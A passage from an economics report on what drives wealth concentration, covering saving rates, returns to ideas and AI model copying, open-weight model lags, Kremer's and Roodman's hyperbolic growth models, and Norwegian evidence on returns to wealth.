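The highest savers eventually end up with nearly all the wealth, even if they didn't start out the richest. Their reasons for saving don't matter as long as they keep doing it. Larger fortunes may also earn higher returns, partly through access to private investments, but the argument from saving doesn't depend on this. Attitudes to risk also affect wealth shares. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, almost all wealth eventually goes to people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. The wealth of investors who take less risk grows more slowly, and those who take much more risk eventually lose too much to keep up.

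Very patient people have existed before without taking over the economy. Trammell says this is because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Imas adds that rich people often accumulate wealth to be admired, and then buy things or build libraries. Trammell and Patel expect trusts and other ways of binding one's heirs to become more common, and in an automated economy an heir who spent the fortune could not earn it back by working. This is plausible, but it is the part of the argument with the least evidence. A saving gap would have to last for a dozen doublings. At today's growth rates that would take centuries, and no family has shown that it can commit its descendants for so long. With explosive growth it might take a few decades, within the lifetime of the person who made the fortune, which would make the commitment easier to keep.

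In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the conclusion follows from the premises and calls it basic math. He objects to the unstated premises, especially that humans remain the main owners and that their property rights survive. If AI systems can own capital, the most patient investor may well be an AI.

### Evidence from past saving

*Testing Piketty's Hypothesis on the Drivers of Income Inequality* (Góes, 2025) uses data from 18 advanced economies between 1980 and 2012 to estimate what happens in each country after an unexpected one-point rise in r − g, the gap between the return on capital and economic growth. The income share of the top 1% fell in at least three quarters of the countries. Capital's share of income showed no lasting rise.

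Piketty objected to an earlier version because it measured returns by government bond yields, and the very rich earn more than that. Góes answers that the difference in level doesn't matter if the two returns move together. In Federal Reserve data, the return of the top 1% rises by 1.3 points for each one-point rise in the ten-year Treasury yield. This is weaker support than it appears, because Góes calculates the group's return from the growth of its assets, which includes new saving. Using returns implied by the national accounts instead gave responses close to zero, which doesn't support Piketty either.

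These results are weak evidence about full automation, since Trammell and Patel agree that the mechanism failed while capital and labour were complements. The finding about saving is more relevant. In at least three quarters of the countries, the national saving rate fell after r − g rose, and Góes thinks this offset much of the expected effect on capital's share. Saving rates evidently respond to economic conditions, whereas the formula for R holds them fixed. But R depends on the ratio of two owners' saving rates. If both cut their saving by a third, the ratio stays the same and shares only change more slowly. We cannot tell from national data whether the ratio changed.

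### How high savers lower the interest rate

A shift of income towards high savers also changes the return that everyone earns. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, works this out in a model where workers own nothing and capitalists value wealth for its own sake. The richer the capitalists are, the lower the return at which they are willing to hold their wealth. In the long run the interest rate is

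ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the capitalists' wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ is the strength of their taste for wealth. With ρ at 5%, the rate is 4% when θW is 0.25 and 2% when θW is 1.5. Albrecht mentions the same possibility in passing: if wealthy people become more patient, they will go on accumulating at lower returns.

AI capital in the model does work that people used to do. While firms are deploying it, conventional capital and AI labour expand together and the return on capital stays flat, as Trammell and Patel assume. Deployment eventually runs into limits on data, power or organizations' ability to absorb it, and the return falls again. Because the required return falls while the return on capital is flat, the economy can settle in either of two states, one with little capital and one with a lot.

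If investors were rational, an economy that started in the low state would stay there. To reach the high state, it needs a period of excessive optimism in which investors overvalue AI capital and build a great deal of it. Interest rates rise during this boom. If investors build enough capital before they correct their mistake, the economy continues to the high state, where interest rates are lower than before the boom. Otherwise, it falls back to the low state.

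The capitalists in this model are all alike, so it cannot show one owner displacing another. But if owners reinvested different fixed fractions of their income, their wealth shares would diverge quickly during the boom and more slowly afterwards, as the return fell. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also uses saving as a stabilizer. When capital is scarce, its return jumps, owners save most of the extra income, and the ratio of capital to output recovers. Wealth concentrates in that simulation because returns differ persistently between owners.

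Workers in Caballero's high state earn higher wages because they have more conventional capital to work with, but they receive a smaller share of output because AI does a growing part of the labour. Their share is inversely proportional to the total supply of human and AI labour. If workers started with two thirds of output and AI came to supply three times as much labour as they do, their share would settle at 17%.

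## Who captures the increasing returns from ideas

If all owners earn the same return, their wealth can diverge only if they save different amounts. An owner with a better design earns a higher return because they get more output from the same machines and workers. The design is nonrival, meaning that any number of factories can use it at once. Whether it widens the gap between two owners depends on how many of those factories the inventor owns.

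### Why inventors need market power

Suppose a firm spends $1 million designing a machine and $100 making each copy. The average cost is $1,100 at a thousand copies and $101 at a million, so the larger seller has an advantage. But a rival that copies the design for free can sell at $100 from the start, and at that price the inventor never recovers the $1 million design cost.

Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), built this problem into growth theory. He treats technology as nonrival but "partially excludable", meaning its owner can stop some people from using it or charge them for it. In his model, perfect competition can't fund private research because, with constant returns to machines and labour, paying each its marginal product uses up all the revenue and leaves nothing for the inventor. The inventor therefore needs enough monopoly power to charge more than the cost of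 production.

A patent gives an inventor the legal right to stop others from using a design, usually for twenty years from filing, but the inventor has to publish the design in exchange. The patent holder can also license the design to rivals, which spreads the technology and earns the holder part of the gain as royalties. Secrecy has no time limit, and it suits methods that customers can't see in the finished product. It fails when staff take what they know to another employer, or when rivals work out the method by taking the product apart.

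Just knowing that something is possible can help a rival. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

### How much innovators keep

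The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity growth with profits above a normal return on capital, where innovators' gains should appear. He estimated that innovators kept roughly 7% of the gain at first, and that competition then eroded their profits by about 20% a year. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices. The 2.2% figure depends on what counts as a normal return, and it covers all productivity growth, including improvements that nobody tried to sell.

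Estimates from data on individual firms are less extreme. One firm's research helps another by giving it ideas but hurts it by taking its customers. Firms that use similar technology but sell different things mostly help each other. To separate the two effects, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured how close firms are in technology, using the classes in which they patent, and in their markets, using the industries in which they sell. They used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research to estimate causal effects, and found that the gross social return to research was at least twice the private return.

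Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015, with 1,985 firms. They estimated a marginal social return to research of 57.7% and a marginal private return of 13.6%, and found that the ratio between the two had risen from about three to about four. The spillovers are probably real, but their size is less certain. Using only the variation in research spending that came from tax credits reduced the estimated link between other firms' research and a firm's market value by two thirds, though it barely changed the estimated effect on productivity.

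An inventor with a low capture rate can still pull ahead in wealth share, depending on how much of the gain reaches any particular rival. If the other 44 percentage points were spread evenly over a hundred firms, each would gain less than half a point, and the inventor would still be well ahead of every one of them. But if a single rival received all 44 points, the inventor would fall behind.

### From leaks to exponents

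The own-size exponent p and the common exponent c can express who captures the returns from ideas. Suppose an actor's stock of ideas is proportional to its wealth, and its growth rate is proportional to the ideas it can use. If ideas never leak to other actors, p is 1. If every idea reaches everyone immediately, p is 0 and the whole effect appears in c.

For cases in between, let σ be the fraction of each actor's ideas that the other can use:

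growth rate = a × (own wealth + σ × rival's wealth)

Leaks go both ways here, so the leader also learns from the follower. Solving for the growth factor G that takes the leader from a 60:40 split to 99:1 gives

| Fraction of ideas that leaks (σ) | Growth factor (G) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 196 | 7.6 |
| 25% | 1,600 | 11 |
| 50% | 114,000 | 17 |
| 75% | 39 billion | 35 |
| 90% | about 10^27 | 90 |
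| 100% | never | never |

In the equations, a finite-time takeover still happens with any constant leak below 100%. Once the leader is far ahead, the follower's growth rate is about σ times the leader's, just as if it saved σ times as much. But with a leak of three quarters, the takeover requires the leader to grow 39-billion-fold, and it would very likely run out of something first. The 0% row describes places with no contact, like the regions separated by rising seas that the economist Michael Kremer compared.

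Most leaks are really delays. Suppose technology alone sets growth rates, and the follower always has the technology that the leader had some fixed time ago. The follower's growth rate today is then the leader's growth rate one lag earlier. Adding up both gives the share ratio:

R = R₀ × (leader's growth over the latest lag) / (leader's growth over the lag before the start)

where "growth" means the factor by which the leader's wealth rose. As with the follower that trailed by 16 years in the earlier example, the ratio rises only if growth accelerates. It can rise only by as much as the leader now gains within a single lag.

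### Train once, deploy many

Epoch AI argues that AI gives owners of computer chips another source of increasing returns. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. With twice the chips, it can run twice as many copies and also put twice as much computing into training, which makes each copy more productive.

To measure the effect, Epoch AI assumes that output doubles when the computing spent on running a model (I) doubles, and that training (T) can substitute for running at a fixed rate. Distillation, for example, means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, which costs more in training and saves computing afterwards. Having a model make many attempts and keeping the best does the reverse. If ten times more training saves as much as a 10^c-fold cut in running costs, output is proportional to

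I × T^c

This c is Epoch AI's symbol and is unrelated to the common exponent. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling both kinds of computing quadruples output.

The argument has limits, most of which Epoch AI points out. Developers have observed the substitution over only a few orders of magnitude. It also can't continue indefinitely, because a model needs at least about one arithmetic operation to produce an original token, which is roughly a fragment of a word. And the calculation holds prices fixed, although a large increase in output would lower them.

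Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AI systems make chips and reinvest everything. If K is the stock of chips and q the fraction used for training,

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c and dT/dt = q × K

Growth is hyperbolic. Epoch AI's informal explanation is that T doubles whenever K does, so each doubling of chips multiplies the growth rate by 2^c. Its equations imply a slower increase, because accumulated training lags behind a fast-growing stock of chips. Dividing the first equation by the second shows that K eventually rises as T^(1+c), so the growth rate rises as K^(c/(1+c)), or K^0.5 when c is 1. An owner that keeps its models private would then have p = 0.5 and, as in the earlier example, would need about 1,600 times as many chips to go from 60:40 to 99:1. If each model instead came from a fresh training run of fixed length on a fixed fraction of the chips, p would be 1 and a 196-fold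 increase would be enough.

The chips are rival goods. The trained model is nonrival, but its developer can keep it on its own servers and sell only the answers. As long as it does, the whole gain from scale goes to whoever owns the computing. If c is 1 and one developer has ten times as much computing as another, it can produce a hundred times as much when both train their own models, but only ten times as much when the smaller developer gets a copy of the larger one's model.

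A copier also doesn't have to train its own models. In the chip economy with q at one half, a follower with free access to the leader's models could use all its chips to run them, and would grow twice as fast as the leader. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come close to providing this access, though the best model available at a given time is usually not open-weight.

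### How AI developers copy one another

The developers with the least computing power have the most to gain from copying. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI concludes that copying probably can't make up for a gap that large.

Researchers move between rich and poorer laboratories in both directions, and those at rich ones also read what poorer ones publish. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less training compute. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run.

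Training on a rival's outputs probably helps more. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 72% for R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 34%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this copying cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. The leader can limit such copying by keeping its strongest models for itself or for selected customers.

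A leader that does so can still use those models for its own research. Epoch AI thinks this advantage is small today but may widen the gap within a few years, even if the ratio of computing power stays the same. This advantage would move part of the effect of ideas from the common exponent back into p.

### How far the followers trail

So far, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. The difference was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects measurements on other tasks, some of which show longer lags. In tests of hacking skills, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four to seven months earlier.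 Previous tests had shown a gap of six to ten months.

| Date | What the test measured | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

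It's hard to see a trend in these figures, because the tests differ. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) do claim one in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, which measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era of AI development. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning models and between 4.8 and 6 months to match the first widely used agents, and the paper concludes that the time halves with each era. With only three eras, this is suggestive at best. Closed developers have also released better models by the time an open model matches the one that began an era.

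Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models' lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

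A single release can quickly change how far apart competitors appear to be. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that only ten weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. His estimate doesn't strictly conflict with Kimi K3's results, which were mostly on general benchmarks.

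### What falling prices do to the leader's gains

A developer can be ahead and still capture little of the value of its lead. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the lowest cost at which any model could reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) records a 600-fold drop in the price of a token from GPT-3 in 2020 to the more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, or roughly fourfold a year.

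Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose between three- and eighteenfold a year, because the models got larger and did more reasoning per question. Open models supplied much of the cheap and middle range of the market, while closed models supplied the top. Buyers can therefore get last year's capability for very little money, while leading developers can charge more for models that are a few months ahead.

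Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how long that position lasts. They used weekly sales from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing one line of code. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of that lost share. Existing models mostly kept their prices, so hardly any of the loss came from price cuts. Customers left for new models that offered more for the money.

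These losses are for a single model, and its developer does better. Zhang and colleagues found that after a release put a developer ahead of the other leading ones, its lead in capability shrank by half in roughly 12 to 17 months, and the extra revenue showed no measurable decline within a year. But a developer has to keep releasing models to hold its share. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a developer that stopped would lose 87% of its share in a year, and that if all the closed developers stopped together, each would still lose about 40% to open-weight models and other alternatives.

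OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to leave, so these rates are probably higher than they would be among large companies with long contracts. Even on OpenRouter, models used for role-play took seven months to lose half their share, and those used for translation didn't lose any. So switching costs let a leader keep customers after rivals have caught up technically.

### When a lead of a few months matters

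The formula for a copying lag gives the value of such leads. In the table's scenario, an economy that doubles every 25 years starts with a 60:40 split, then grows faster while the follower stays a fixed number of months behind.

| Leader's doubling time over the latest lag | Leader's share, 4-month lag | Leader's share, 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 60% | 60% |
| 1 year | 65% | 69% |
| 3 months | 79% | 88% |
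| 1 month | 96% | 99.5% |

At growth rates near today's, a lead of four or seven months barely changes wealth shares. It becomes decisive when the leader's wealth doubles every few weeks. The AI industry is closer to that pace than the economy as a whole. The growth figures that Zhang and colleagues cite imply that revenue doubles about every seven and a half months at OpenAI and every five and a half months at Anthropic.

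The table assumes that the follower needs only technology. A follower that has the leader's methods but can't buy chips will grow more slowly than the formula implies, and governments can try to cause this with export controls.

The split also depends on whether the lag shrinks as growth speeds up. If copying speeds up in step with the leader's growth, as Cloutier and colleagues' figures might suggest, the leader gains no more during each lag than before and the split stays near 60:40. If the lag can't fall below the length of a three-month training run, a leader whose wealth doubles every two weeks would pass 99:1.

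## Population, technology and hyperbolic growth in history

Ideas that spread to everyone raise the common exponent c, and the longest-running evidence of this comes from world population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, argued that for most of the past million years the human population grew faster the larger it was, because more people had more ideas and better technology fed more people.

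### How people and ideas feed each other

The first half of Kremer's model comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. Output depends on technology (A), population (N) and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × N^α

Because land is fixed, α is below 1, and income per person, A × N^(α−1), falls as the population rises. There is some income y* at which births equal deaths. Above it the population grows, and below it the population shrinks, so it settles at

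N = (A/y*)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 2/3, doubling technology eventually supports eight times as many people at the same income per person. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this half of the loop by comparing countries before industrialization, and found that better technology led to denser populations but not to significantly higher incomes.

The second half is about ideas, which are nonrival. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. With h for each person's contribution,

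growth rate of A = h × N

From the first half, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of N = (h/(1−α)) × N

In this report's notation, c is 1. The solution is a hyperbola in which population is inversely proportional to the time left before some date T, so the population doubles every time half the remaining time passes.

The exponent is exactly 1 only if each invention improves technology by the same percentage. If each invention instead adds the same absolute amount, the growth rate rises as N^α, or roughly N^(2/3). Doubling the population then raises the growth rate by 59% instead of 100%.

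### A million years of estimates

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from a million years ago, when there were perhaps 125,000 *Homo erectus*, to 1990. He fitted a line to the growth rates for 37 periods and found that the annual growth rate rises by 0.524 percentage points for each additional billion people. The line passes almost exactly through the origin.

| Start of period | Population | Growth per year | Growth at 0.524% per billion people |
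|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but most of that variation comes from the twentieth century. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the figure fell to 62%. He got similar results from three other sets of population estimates, although one of them covers only five periods.

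Kremer also estimated the exponent from the data and got values between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the data ended with the 1960s or the 1980s. He says to take these estimates "with a grain of salt", since a wide range of exponents fits almost equally well.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The hyperbolic curve for world population predates Kremer's explanation of it. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most species because individuals compete for food, whereas people can communicate and join forces against nature. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The curve gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided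 by the number of years left until the date in the title.

The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was von Foerster's birthday and that his paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The curve was a serious fit, and Kremer's line gives nearly the same curve. If the population had followed Kremer's line from 1960, it would have reached infinity around 2023.

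| Year | Population from the 1960 formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2024 | 76 billion | 8.2 billion |

For three decades the real population was slightly ahead of the formula. Umpleby pointed this out in *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (*Science*, 1987). The formula began to overshoot in the 1990s. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. When the formula's doomsday date passed last month, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

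### Why the loop broke

Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in 1963 and had fallen below 1% by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). At today's population, Kremer's line would give growth of more than 4% a year. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* puts the average number of births per woman at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

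Kremer's fuller model includes the demographic transition, the move from high birth and death rates to low ones, and attributes it to the accelerating feedback between population and technology. People can have only so many children, which limits how fast the population can grow. Technology eventually improves too fast for the population to keep pace, so income per person starts to rise. Above some level of income, people choose smaller families, partly because higher wages mean they give up more income when they spend time raising children, and partly because they spend more on each child's education.

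As a result, more output no longer led to more people. More people can still produce more ideas, but this no longer causes explosive growth. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, technology's long-run growth rate is proportional to population growth, so it falls towards zero once the population levels off.

A hyperbola can therefore fit two thousand years of data, keep fitting for another thirty, and then fail badly within a generation. The 1960 data showed little sign that this would happen.

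### World output and the year 2047

Output can keep driving innovation when population doesn't, because richer societies spend more on research. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) therefore repeats the exercise with the value of everything the world produced from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion a year, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400. Until about 1800 it mostly reflects the population series, so it provides little independent evidence about early growth.

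Roodman's model adds chance by making growth at each moment depend on a random shock, as well as on a power of current output and a constant drift. Shocks have lasting effects, since an early invention makes the economy larger, and a larger economy grows faster. In 20 simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC, one economy explodes by 3000 BC, while some still haven't by AD 5000.

Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates the exponent at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, it gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, give or take 16 years. The probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, but that figure depends on the form of the model being right, which is the main thing in doubt.

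Recent growth is well below the rate the hyperbola requires. With an exponent of 0.55, a smooth path to infinity in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output actually grew about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period. Roodman also refitted the model to the data available before each date and compared its forecasts with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the forecast range, and all four observations since 1990 were low. Growth accelerated more in the nineteenth century than a smooth curve allows, and less in recent decades.

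Roodman nevertheless thinks that explosive growth follows from standard theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. Each generation, it reinvests enough to increase every input by the amount of output. In the first generation, every input doubles. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Adding 4 to each input then triples them all, and output rises ninefold to 36. Output grows 49-fold in the next generation. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does.

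Roodman doesn't forecast infinite output, because new ideas take time to spread, which rules it out, as in Ord's argument about generation times. When he added natural resources that production uses up, a simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and he considers AI the most likely cause of another acceleration.

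### A smooth curve or a few jumps

The early population data are very poor. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological datasets that use radiocarbon dates to track population, and the better-grounded ones were if anything slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. Growth clearly accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a one-off transition fits at least as well.

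The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a version with several jumps. In a 2000 paper he modelled two million years of output as a sum of exponential growth modes, each with a fixed growth rate. In this model, a fast-growing part of the economy starts out too small to notice and eventually dominates the total. The agricultural and industrial revolutions mark the times when a faster mode took over. Hanson extrapolated from these to a future mode in which output doubles in days or weeks, so rejecting the smooth curve doesn't rule out another explosion in growth.

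Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the smooth curve in a reply to Garfinkel. He conceded that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since an error of 50% in the population of AD 1 would change the result. But he argued that growth after 1500, where the data are best, accelerated continuously, and that three exponentials fit it badly. A model with several growth rates also has more parameters to adjust, so it ought to fit better than it does.

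Roodman replied that Garfinkel mostly tested whether the exponent is 1, when any exponent above zero leads to a finite date. He accepted that growth may come in bursts, and that the bursts may all be over. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past, which seems about right. A positive c is well supported between 1500 and the 1960s and plausible before that, but nobody can measure its value to within a factor of two.

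Whether growth follows a smooth curve or comes in jumps matters for wealth shares. If it comes in jumps, whoever enters the new mode first pulls ahead, even if they start small. Suppose a region with 1% of world output starts growing at 5% a year while everyone else grows at 0.1%. After 94 years, it produces half of world output. World growth accelerates over that period, even though the region's own growth rate never changes.

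### What the totals hide

These fits all use world totals, so they can't separate the common exponent, c, from the own-size exponent, p. If each region's growth rate rose with the world's size to the power c times its own size to the power p, and shares stayed roughly constant, the world's growth rate would rise with its size to the power c + p.

Kremer attributes the whole effect to c. As long as technology can spread, "even with an arbitrarily long lag", he sees no reason for larger countries to grow faster. Belgium had far fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and was far richer, because it had the skills and institutions to use inventions from everywhere.

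His regional data support him. In 200 BC China had about 42 million people and Europe 26 million, a ratio of 1.6. By 1975 China's population had grown 20-fold, and the ratio had fallen to 1.3. If the two regions had been isolated and p had been 1, the two-actor formula would have given a ratio of 13 in 1975. These ratios measure only population, though, and Europe's share of output rose a great deal after 1800 without a matching rise in its share of population.

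### Regions cut off by the sea

To find whether a region's own population affected how fast its technology advanced, Kremer needed regions that couldn't learn from one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, nearly ended contact among the Old World (Eurasia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If population density was about the same everywhere at the start, regions with more land had more people and should have advanced faster.

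| Region | Land, million km² | People around 1500 | People per km² | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | no figure |

By 1500, regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and calendars. Australia was third, and its people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area made no difference, the chance of the four still inhabited regions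 ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Those odds count against coincidence, but they don't show that population was the reason. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals. Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia's advantage came largely from species suited to farming, and from an east–west shape that let crops spread through similar climates. Of the 14 large mammals that people domesticated before the twentieth century, 13 came from Eurasia or North Africa, one from South America and none from Australia. This explanation predicts almost the same ranking as Kremer's, and five regions are too few to distinguish between the two. Both can also be true, since farming supports more people, who then have more ideas.

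The model fits the sizes of the gaps less well than their order. To match the Old World's density, Kremer needed growth to respond to population about six times as strongly as in his world data. With that value, the Old World's population would have reached infinity about 70 years after 1500. The model also predicts that the Old World would be 188 times as populous as the Americas, but the ratio in his data was 29.

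If population densities were equal at the start, as Kremer assumes, an own-size exponent of about 0.4 would reproduce the 29:1 ratio. But his population estimate for the Americas is at the low end of a wide range. If 50 million people lived there, the ratio was 8:1 and the exponent would be about 0.2. No positive exponent reproduces the gap with Australia, because its density in 1500 was below the assumed starting level. Poor land probably explains some of this low density, since more than half of Australia is desert.

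Even if population size caused the whole divergence between the Old World and the Americas, that divergence was very slow. The Old World started with about twice as many people as the Americas and had 29 times as many after 11,500 years of near-complete isolation.

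## Whether larger fortunes earn higher returns

Economists can check directly whether larger fortunes grow faster, because tax records show what each modern household's wealth earned from year to year. Kremer had no such records for the regions cut off by the sea, so he had to infer how fast they grew from their eventual population densities.

If the rich do earn higher returns, there are two possible reasons. Wealth itself may raise the return, for example because banks pay more interest on large deposits. Xavier Gabaix, Jean-Michel Lasry, Pierre-Louis Lions and Benjamin Moll call this scale dependence in *The Dynamics of Inequality* (2016). The other possibility is type dependence, in which some people earn high returns at any level of wealth, because they invest well or tolerate risk, and get rich as a result.

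Scale dependence and type dependence both produce the same pattern in any one year, with larger fortunes earning higher returns, but they affect wealth shares differently. An investor who lost half their money would then earn a lower return under scale dependence but the same return under type dependence. Only scale dependence gives a positive own-size exponent p. Type dependence produces a fixed gap in growth rates, much like a difference in saving.

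### How much returns rise with wealth

Norway is one of the few countries where economists can measure returns on wealth for nearly everyone, because its wealth tax requires people to report what they own. In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (2020), Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues calculated yearly returns for Norwegian taxpayers from 2005 to 2015. They took the income and capital gains from each person's assets, subtracted interest on debts, and divided by the value of the assets. They adjusted for purchases and sales, so new saving doesn't count as a return.

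People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned returns 18 percentage points higher before tax than people at the 10th, and 10 points higher after tax. Much of the gap is the cost of debt for people at the 10th percentile, who owe about $32,000 more than they own.

Financial wealth, which leaves out houses, private firms and debts, gives a better idea of the slope. The average return rose from −0.4% at the 10th percentile, where people had about $1,600, to 1.2% at the 90th, where they had about $115,000. That is roughly 0.85 percentage points for each tenfold increase in wealth. Some of the increase is a reward for risk, because richer people hold more shares.

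To separate scale from type, Fagereng and colleagues looked at how a person's return changed as that person moved up or down the wealth ranking. This lowered the estimated gap in returns between the 10th and 90th percentiles from 18 percentage points to 11 before tax, and from 10 to 8 after tax. So the same people earn higher returns when they are richer, although debts still account for part of the effect.

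Bank deposits provide a cleaner test, because the Norwegian government insures them up to about $260,000, so depositors below that limit bear no risk. Balances ten times larger earned interest rates about 0.86 percentage points higher, and this difference barely changed when Fagereng and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between depositors. This is good evidence of scale dependence, but only for modest sums. The type of depositor also mattered, since more educated people tended to choose banks that paid more.

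For much larger sums, Trammell and Patel rely on Piketty's figures for American university endowments between 1980 and 2010. Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2% a year after inflation and management costs, while endowments under $100 million earned 6.2%. If a typical small endowment had $50 million and the three universities had about $20 billion each, returns rose by about 1.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Piketty argues that large funds earn more because they can hire better managers and choose from more investments. But Harvard's endowment is large partly because its investments did well, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from differences between investors that don't depend on size.

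### How much of the gap is pay for risk

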